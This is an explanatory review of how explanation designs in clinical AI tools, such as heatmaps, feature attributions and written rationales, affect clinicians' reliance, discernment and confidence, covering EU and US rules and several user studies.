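# How explanation design affects clinicians' use of AI recommendations: evidence on discernment and confidence

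## What clinical AI tools show clinicians, and why explanations are expected

Clinical AI tools are programs that analyse a patient's images, test results or records and give a clinician a recommendation, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment to consider. Radiologists already use them to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. Many of these tools use black-box models, which produce an output without showing the reasons for it. Developers therefore often add a transparency feature, which is anything shown beside a recommendation to help the user judge it. An explanation is a transparency feature that gives reasons for a particular recommendation. Confidence scores and records of past accuracy are transparency features but not explanations, though they may be just as useful.

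Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and software reads his chest X-ray before the doctor does. The software suggests pneumonia. Products differ in what else they show the doctor. The wording and figures in this table are invented.

| Transparency feature | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| None (bare output) | "Pneumonia suspected" |
| Confidence score | "Pneumonia, 82%" |
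| Heatmap | The X-ray with a red and yellow patch over the lower right lung |
| Feature attribution | A bar chart: shadow on the X-ray +30 points, temperature +12, white cell count +10 |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier X-rays that resemble this one, each with its confirmed diagnosis |
| Written explanation | "Patchy shadow in the right lower zone. With fever, this favours infection over fluid." |
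| Performance record | "Tested on 5,000 X-rays from six hospitals. Found 91% of pneumonias; false alarm on 14% of clear X-rays. Less accurate on portable X-rays." |

### How the displays are made

The bare output and the confidence score come from the same calculation. Software standardises the pixel values and resizes the image, then the model passes the result through many layers of arithmetic to produce a number for pneumonia. If the number is above a cut-off the developer chose, the screen shows the word "pneumonia".

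A pneumonia score of 82% is the chance that the patient has pneumonia only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 82 in 100 X-rays with that score show pneumonia. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, explains that the raw score measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and a model can give a high score to a wrong answer. Some tools estimate reliability separately. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times with different parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A deep ensemble compares the answers of several independently trained models. Wide disagreement is a reason to have a human look at the case first.

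Grad-CAM is a common way to make a heatmap. It works backwards from the pneumonia score to the last layer of the network that still keeps a map of the image, and estimates how much each region of that map contributed to the score. The map is coarse, so the doctor sees a blurred patch rather than the outline of a lesion.

A tool can produce the bar chart only if it reads the patient's record as well as the X-ray. SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory, treats the inputs as players who share the credit for the score. It estimates how the score changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others, and averages those changes into a "fair share". The shares add up to the difference between the patient's score and the tool's average score across patients. If the average is 30% and this man's score is 82%, the chart divides the 52-point difference into 30, 12 and 10. LIME,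 an alternative method, blanks out patches of the image in many combinations, records how the score changes and fits a simpler model to the results. Its output can change with the settings.

To find similar cases, the model converts every X-ray to a long list of numbers, and a search picks out the earlier X-rays with the closest numbers. The usefulness of the comparison depends on the archive, so the doctor has to check whether it includes patients like this one. A related display, the counterfactual, is an altered image that shows how this X-ray would have to look for the model to classify it as "no pneumonia".

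Written explanations now usually come from vision-language models, which generate the rationale along with the answer. Developers train these models on paired images and text. The performance record is the simplest of all to produce, because someone only has to run the tool on X-rays with known diagnoses and count its correct and incorrect answers. It describes how the tool performs in general and doesn't explain the suggestion about this man.

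### Reasons worked out afterwards

Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME are post hoc methods, which means they are separate procedures applied to a finished model to explain an answer it has already given. Developers can instead build a model to be interpretable from the start, such as one that classifies an image by comparing its regions with typical examples of each disease. But post hoc methods dominate in practice, according to Durak and colleagues, because so many of the radiology tools in use are black boxes.

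An explanation can therefore misrepresent how the model reached its answer even when that answer is right. Durak and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect, as when the red patch on a heatmap covers the shadow a radiologist would have picked out. It is faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. Doctors can see whether a heatmap is plausible, but they can't tell by looking whether it is also faithful.

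The review describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively scrambled what a model had learned, and several widely used heatmap methods still produced much the same pictures. Those heatmaps reflected edges and textures in the image rather than what the model had learned. In a mammography test, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert-marked lesion only about 41% of the time, and two variants of the method did worse. Of 179 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that included some form of explanation, only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

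Written explanations have the same weakness. A fluent paragraph about a patchy shadow may give plausible reasons that played no part in the model's answer. Some researchers go further and call post hoc explanation a category error in high-stakes medicine. They prefer interpretable models wherever these perform about as well as opaque ones.

### Reliance, trust and confidence

Reliance is whether the doctor acts on the suggestion, here by treating the man for pneumonia. Trust is the doctor's attitude towards the tool, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The two can differ, so a doctor who distrusts the tool may still follow it at the end of a night shift, or may trust it in general but overrule a suggestion that looks wrong.

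Clinicians over-rely on an AI tool when they follow a wrong recommendation and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. Discernment is the ability to avoid both.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), another review for radiologists, describes reliance as a spectrum from mistrust of algorithms to automation bias, with the best performance somewhere in between. The spectrum is useful, but how often clinicians agree with a tool is a poor guide to how well they use it. If a tool is right on 80 of 100 X-rays, one doctor might follow the 80 right suggestions and reject the 20 wrong ones. Another might also follow 80 suggestions but choose them at random, accepting about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both doctors would sit at the same point on the spectrum, even though the second showed no discernment.

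Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor can also check a wrong suggestion carefully and still accept it.

"Confidence" has three senses in this field, and a finding that explanations "increase confidence" may hold for only one of them. Decision confidence is how sure the doctor is of the final diagnosis. Confidence in the tool is how ready the doctor feels to use it in practice. The confidence score is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A doctor might see a score of 82%, feel only fairly sure that the patient has pneumonia, and still be happy to use the tool again. Calibration applies to doctors as well as models. A well-calibrated doctor is right in about nine out of ten of the cases where they feel 90% sure. If an explanation raises that doctor's decision confidence without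 improving their accuracy, it makes them overconfident.

### Who answers for the decision

Part of the demand for explanations comes from professional accountability. Durak and colleagues write that radiologists remain accountable for their clinical judgments, although legal liability for harm may also fall on hospitals and manufacturers, depending on the country and the circumstances. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* likewise insists that radiologists keep the final authority to accept or override the software's findings. These are professional opinions, not statements of law, but a doctor who signs a report may have to defend it to a colleague, a patient or a court, and a score alone gives little support. Durak and colleagues compare such a score to a pathology report that read only "Malignant, confidence: 94%", which would be too little to support many high-stakes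 decisions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk systems. Two of its articles directly concern what a clinician sees.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires enough transparency for deployers (those who use the system, such as hospitals) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must give the system's level of accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". The Act's requirement to report accuracy is therefore firmer than its requirement to provide explanations such as heatmaps.

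Article 14 concerns human oversight. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the Act itself calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
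- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Neither article requires the provider to give a reason for each recommendation. The Act gives the person affected by an individual decision, not the clinician, a right to an explanation, but Durak and colleagues note that this right does not apply to medical devices. Official guidance supports explanations more strongly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group reads the Act and the medical device rules together as a framework for transparent and explainable devices.

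These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Under the original timetable, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

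The same regulation may also narrow the duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited. Tools that reach the market before the start date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Tools meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A chest X-ray tool that goes on sale in early 2028 and isn't meant for public authorities need never meet Article 13 or 14 unless its design changes significantly.

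In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 not to do so, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), expects the debate to resume when the device rules are next revised.

### What US guidance asks for

In the United States, whether some software counts as a medical device depends partly on the explanations it gives. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it currently interprets this exemption in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). To qualify, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that it must not analyse medical images. The chest X-ray tool therefore remains a device whatever explanation it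 displays. For devices of that kind, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued non-binding transparency principles in 2024.

Explanations matter more for tools that work from the patient's record. Under Criterion 4, the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data, with the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overload. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis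 for the recommendation.

*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, includes an example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Although the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the software fails Criterion 4 because the clinician cannot properly tell which inputs it uses, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Requiring that last item comes close to requiring feature attribution.

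The guidance links this to automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the tool gave no prompt). If the tool wrongly suggests pneumonia and the doctor treats the man for it, the doctor has made an error of commission. If the tool does not flag a small tumour on the same X-ray and the doctor does not look for one, the error is one of omission.

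The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways. Some may need usability testing. But the guidance sets no threshold for how many wrong recommendations clinicians must catch.

### The assumption behind the rules

European law and US guidance both rely on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is a bad one. In some cases this should work. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung have learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and some pneumonia models have relied on traces of portable X-ray equipment. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would reveal the problem. But Durak and colleagues, who favour explanations, warn that a persuasive one may strengthen unwarranted trust in the tool.

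Suppose the man with the cough has heart failure and the tool wrongly suggests pneumonia. The assumption is that a doctor who sees the red patch, the bar chart or the paragraph of reasons is more likely to reject the suggestion than one who sees only the word "pneumonia".

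## How an explanation could help or mislead, and how studies tell the difference

Researchers have proposed four accounts of how an explanation affects the person who sees it. One is that it makes the tool's answer easier to check, and only this would give the doctor treating the man with heart failure a better chance of rejecting the tool's diagnosis of pneumonia. The other three are that the explanation persuades the doctor by sounding competent, fixes the doctor's mind on the tool's answer, or has no effect because the doctor doesn't read it.

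### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice rather than a fixed human weakness. Accepting a recommendation takes no effort, so people weigh the effort of checking it against what they gain by being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They argue that earlier experiments found no such benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone.

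They tested this idea on mazes, with 731 lay participants across five experiments. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the AI's proposed path. The line did not clearly affect over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which are hard to solve unaided. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than the suggestion alone. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

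In a small exploratory test, the researchers turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer. But the maze is an unusually favourable case, because whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall. A heatmap has no equivalent of the wall. If fluid from heart failure casts a shadow on the lower right lung, a red patch over it looks the same as it would for an infection. The doctor knows which region affected the score but must still work out what the shadow is. A heatmap that highlighted a chest drain would be more like the maze, because the doctor could see the mistake.

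Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly predict how people respond to wrong advice. By the same logic, easier checking should also help clinicians confirm right advice, so they should follow it at least as often as before. In the hardest mazes, the highlighted path increased overall accuracy.

### Fluency and anchoring

A written explanation may persuade people because it reads well. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, warn that the fluency of language models can lead people to accept wrong outputs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, describe a broader problem, in which people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In both cases, people become more willing to follow the tool in general, so they will probably follow both right and wrong advice more often.

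Warren and colleagues asked 208 lay participants to assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open two documents the AI had used. Those who received a written explanation used the documents less, although they turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. This fits the fluency account, but it also fits the cost account, because someone who already has a summary has less reason to open the documents. The written directions in the maze experiments did not increase over-reliance, but this is weak evidence against the fluency account because directions such as "left, up, right" are hardly fluent prose.

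Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray may adjust too little from that diagnosis, and a list of supporting reasons makes it easier to keep. If explanations work through anchoring, clinicians should also follow both right and wrong advice more often. But the effect should be weaker if they answer before seeing the advice, because a doctor who has already written down "heart failure" starts from that diagnosis instead. A fluent paragraph could persuade them whether or not they had answered first.

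### Explanations that go unread

Buçinca and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Judging each explanation on its content takes effort, so people tend to form a general rule about when to follow the tool instead. If clinicians ignore an explanation, adding it to the output should not change how often they follow right or wrong advice.

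The proposed remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In an online experiment, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 lay participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. One forcing design showed the suggestion only on request, another delayed it by 30 seconds, and the third asked participants for their own answer first.

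The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing also made participants less likely to follow correct suggestions. If participants had only started reading the explanations carefully, they should have followed correct suggestions at least as often, so some may simply have become more reluctant to take advice.

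The accounts make these predictions, compared with a bare recommendation:

| Account | Following of right advice | Following of wrong advice | What should alter the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checking | Same or higher | Lower | Stronger with hard cases and easy explanations |
| Fluency | Higher | Higher | Weaker if the text is clumsy or visibly flawed |
| Anchoring | Higher | Higher | Weaker if the clinician answers first |
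| Unread explanation | Same | Same | An interface that forces thought may produce an effect |

More than one account may be true. A doctor might check the explanation carefully for one patient and skip it for the next, and an average over both patients would hide the difference.

### Why accuracy is not enough

To test these predictions, researchers need to measure how often clinicians follow the AI's advice when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. The difference between the two rates is a simple measure of discernment.

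When there are only two options, a clinician who rejects a wrong recommendation must choose the right answer. The total number of correct decisions is therefore:

right recommendations × share followed + wrong recommendations × share rejected

In the invented example below, one kind of explanation makes clinicians more willing to follow all of the AI's recommendations, and another helps them check those recommendations. The last two columns give the number of correct decisions in 100 cases.

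| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap | AI right in 80 cases | AI right in 40 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 56 + 12 = 68 | 28 + 36 = 64 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 64 + 10 = 74 | 32 + 30 = 62 |
| Explanation that helps checking | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 60 + 15 = 75 | 30 + 45 = 75 |

With the better tool, the persuasive explanation raises accuracy from 68% to 74%, although clinicians are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Per 100 cases, they gain eight correct decisions by following more right advice and lose two by following more wrong advice. With the worse tool, they gain four and lose six. When the rates of following right and wrong advice rise by the same amount, accuracy improves only if the AI is right more than half the time.

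If a study of the better tool reported only accuracy, it would find almost no difference between the two kinds of explanation, because their totals are 74 and 75. The difference would become obvious if the tool began to fail, perhaps at a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data.

### A gain in accuracy without better error detection

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI also judged each price, using the car's photographs and technical specifications, and was right about 12 of the 16. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

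Mishra and colleagues report that explanations increased "appropriate reliance" from roughly 62% to 65%, but they define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision, which makes it the same as accuracy. Participants followed 69.9% of the AI's right verdicts without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of its wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

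The gain therefore came from following correct advice more often, not from catching more errors. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75% for "appropriate reliance", while the best of the four groups averaged 66.9%.

The results do not rule out a small improvement in discernment. The gap between the follow rates widened from about 10 to 12 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. With explanations, the odds of overriding a wrong verdict could have been anywhere from 31% lower to 20% higher (95% confidence interval). Even the gain in accuracy was only just significant, on a one-sided test.

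The experiment also showed a clearer case of persuasion. Half of the participants, some with explanations and some without, saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They followed correct advice more often than the others did (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed, where the share of wrong advice that participants overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%.

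Agreement between the verdicts was no evidence that the AI was right, because both came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that its accuracy was 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Showing people that the verdicts conflicted did not make them more likely to catch errors. The participants were car buyers, but a medical tool that reports agreement between an X-ray and a patient's record could falsely reassure clinicians in the same way.

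### Cases where the clinician and the tool disagree

Follow rates can mistake agreement with the tool for reliance on it. If the doctor had already settled on pneumonia before the tool wrongly suggested it, accepting the suggestion would count as over-reliance even though it didn't change the diagnosis.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that leave out such cases. Researchers record an answer before the advice and another after it. The formulas, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, amount to this:

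- Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. The clinician's first answer is wrong in 25 of those 80, and the clinician switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 25, so relative AI reliance is 40%. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, the clinician's first answer is right in 15, and the clinician keeps it in 12 of the 15, so relative self-reliance is 80%. The other 60 cases count towards neither measure.

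Studies need both measures because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with those based only on features. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The intervals are too wide to say how large either effect was, but reporting only the first result would have hidden the drop in self-reliance.

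*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes formulas for two other measures, which are less informative because a switch to wrong advice raises them as much as a switch to right advice. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

Studies can report different over-reliance rates from the same decisions because they classify those decisions differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares three systems for classifying each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. When the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the traditional system counts the case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' system excludes it. Cabitza and colleagues' system, designed to measure how far technology dominates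 a decision, classifies it as "detrimental reliance".

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discernment from a general willingness to take advice. Let H be the share of right advice that clinicians follow and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means clinicians follow right and wrong advice equally often. A positive threshold means they tend to reject advice, and a negative one means they tend to accept it.

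In the invented example, the persuasive explanation moves the threshold from −0.14 to −0.42 but raises sensitivity only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84. The explanation that helps clinicians check the AI's recommendation raises sensitivity to 1.35. The small rise with the persuasive explanation occurs because equal changes in percentage points do not correspond to equal distances on the normal curve. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before they see the results.

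In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted right advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a threshold of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. In 16 further conditions with explanations or other added information, Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of change in either measure.

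Researchers disagree about whether the bigger problem is accepting wrong AI advice (over-reliance) or rejecting right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues call over-reliance the most frequent error in experiments. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which people rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, with worse consequences. The findings may differ partly because studies count different cases. A standard over-reliance rate includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI, whereas Berger and colleagues' 34% and 80% cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

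The best threshold is not always zero. Berger and colleagues calculate that clinicians should lean towards accepting the AI's advice if it is more accurate than they are; the reverse may hold if the clinician is more accurate. The harm each type of error would do also matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to checking AI-assisted work, treats over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. A doctor might reasonably accept a doubtful suggestion of pneumonia if missing an infection would do more harm than giving unnecessary antibiotics.

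Signal detection works poorly when a study has very few wrong recommendations. If a clinician sees four and rejects them all, F is zero and z(F) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so zero out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. This makes z(F) finite, but four cases are still very little evidence about that clinician. Combining results across more cases gives a better estimate.

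Berger and colleagues favour a procedure that depends less on discernment. A person and the AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In their calculations, this procedure beat showing people the advice by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in all ten datasets. But the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be expensive if that person were a senior radiologist.

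### Confidence and trust

An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions and still make them more overconfident. Suppose the clinicians using the better tool in the invented example report being, on average, 75% confident in their decisions without explanations and 85% confident with the persuasive ones. Their accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, but their overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grows from 7 percentage points to 11.

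Averages can also hide poor calibration. If a clinician is underconfident about easy cases and overconfident about hard ones, the two errors may cancel out in the average. Researchers therefore group decisions by stated confidence and check how many were correct in each group. They should also look separately at cases where clinicians followed wrong advice, because a doctor who is wrongly sure that a patient has pneumonia may not order the test that would reveal heart failure.

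Researchers can check whether confidence matches how often people are right only if people state their confidence as a probability. Mishra and colleagues recorded it on five verbal levels. Such a scale can show whether people felt surer with an explanation or when they were right, but not whether "very confident" meant right nine times out of ten.

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even with a perfect correlation, researchers could not assess discernment unless they also separated right advice from wrong.

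### What published evaluations measure

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in medicine and other fields. They counted these measures:

| Measure | Studies out of 22 | What it captures |
|---|---:|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | Right and wrong advice combined |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Response to wrong advice |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Response to right advice after a wrong first answer |
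| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Response to wrong advice after a right first answer |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Response to right advice |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | Following, whether or not the advice was right |
| Switch fraction | 8 | Changes of mind, whether or not the advice was right |
| Self-rated confidence | 8 | How sure people felt |

These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis included only experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance and excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the included experiments, more measured over-reliance than under-reliance. If a study reports only over-reliance, general reluctance to follow advice can look like discernment, since people who reject all advice never over-rely.

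Evaluations in healthcare often stop at an earlier stage. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) narrowed 13,860 database records to 274 papers on healthcare applications. They then excluded 84 papers that had no evaluation with users, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, 19 in which people had simulated the AI, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained.

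Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write that most evaluations of explainable AI measure understanding, trust and performance. A clinician may understand an explanation and trust the tool, yet still accept its mistakes. Performance can improve for the same reason it did among the car buyers.

### What the study designs can show

Most controlled evidence about clinicians comes from vignette studies. Researchers choose cases with known answers, decide which recommendations will be wrong, and can assign displays at random. If groups who saw different displays make different decisions, the displays are the likely cause, so these studies test whether an explanation changes a decision more directly than any other design.

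But a doctor reading a vignette can't examine the man again, order a heart scan or ask a colleague, and no patient will suffer from a mistake. If the cost account is right, these differences in effort and stakes affect how carefully people check, so over-reliance could be higher or lower in a vignette than on a ward. Researchers may also include more errors than a working tool would make, so that they have enough to analyse, and people who meet an error in every fourth case may become unusually wary. Vignettes also can't measure effects on patients.

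In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Researchers need that answer to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. But asking for it is also one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, and should weaken anchoring. It may therefore reduce the effect that researchers want to detect. Results from such studies apply most directly to clinics where doctors commit to an opinion before they see the AI's advice.

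In a fixed-order design, every clinician works alone, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and explanations. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, which is useful when few are available. But by the last phase, they have had more practice, may be more tired and know the tool better. If accuracy rises by three points between the last two phases, the explanations may account for all, some or none of the increase. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomizing the order or by giving different displays to different people, as Mishra and colleagues did.

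The number of wrong recommendations often limits a study more than the number of participants. Each car buyer saw four wrong verdicts, so one decision changed that person's over-reliance rate by 25 percentage points. Averaging over 240 people makes the overall rate steadier, but adding more buyers would still only have measured responses to the 16 cars that the AI misjudged. Medical AI errors vary widely. In some, the heatmap is centred outside the lung, while others involve a shadow that specialists would argue about. Explanations may help with some of these errors and not others, so a non-significant result from a handful of errors is weak evidence that an explanation has no effect.

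The choice of participants also affects what a study can show. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly lay people or online workers, and seven simulated the AI. Such experiments can recruit enough people (about 309 on average) to test a general account of judgment. Studies of medical students can show how trainees respond, and trainees will use these tools too.

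Neither kind of sample can show how specialists will respond. Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarize the clinical literature as showing that novices tend to over-rely on AI because they miss more errors, while experts may reject correct advice. An explanation that made everyone more willing to follow a fairly accurate tool might therefore lead students to accept more of its errors and consultants to reject less of its correct advice.

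## Experiments with heatmaps, marked images and similar cases

Several research teams have tested explanations on clinicians reading medical images, and one experiment closely resembles the case of the man with heart failure. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways), and an AI model rated the same three conditions. One aim of the trial was to find out whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*.

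The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine cases, according to the medical news site MDedge. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see predictions alone. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and from models trained to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

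Working alone, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when they saw only its predictions and by 4.4 points when they also saw heatmaps. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover that loss, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The loss was about four times the gain from predictions alone, so biased predictions for one patient in five would roughly cancel the benefit of the more accurate model's predictions for the other four.

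The heatmaps showed the fault by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, in patients over 80. These signs have no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia. In an example the University of Michigan published, the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlighted features were outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. This should have been a favourable case for explanations, like the maze path that ran through a wall.

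### Why a patch in the wrong place gave no warning

A path through a wall is itself an error, but a red patch over a rib is only a clue that the clinician has to interpret. They have to notice that the patch is outside the lungs and accept that it reflects how the model works. They must then realise that the model was responding to bone density, which is a sign of age, and that the prediction is therefore weak evidence about the lungs. The heatmap helps only with the first step. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

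A clinician who works all this out still has to make the diagnosis, because a prediction of pneumonia may be correct even when the model's basis for it is bad. The sensible response is to ignore the prediction and judge the case unaided, which would have returned the clinicians to an accuracy of roughly 73%.

Clinicians may also be used to seeing heatmaps highlight the wrong place. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed 18 X-ray examinations of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 British reporting radiographers, whose job includes writing diagnoses from X-rays. For each examination, they saw the images, then a Grad-CAM heatmap, then the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. They agreed with the verdict in 26 of 30 presentations (86.7%), but with the heatmap's location of the abnormality only 22.2% of the time. If a tool's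 heatmap is often misplaced when its verdict is acceptable, a misplaced heatmap is a poor warning that the verdict is wrong.

The radiographers said they would change their minds in only two responses (0.7%). We can't tell whether they were right to keep their original answers, because the dataset had no confirmed diagnoses for these images and the researchers used the radiographers' own consensus as the correct answer.

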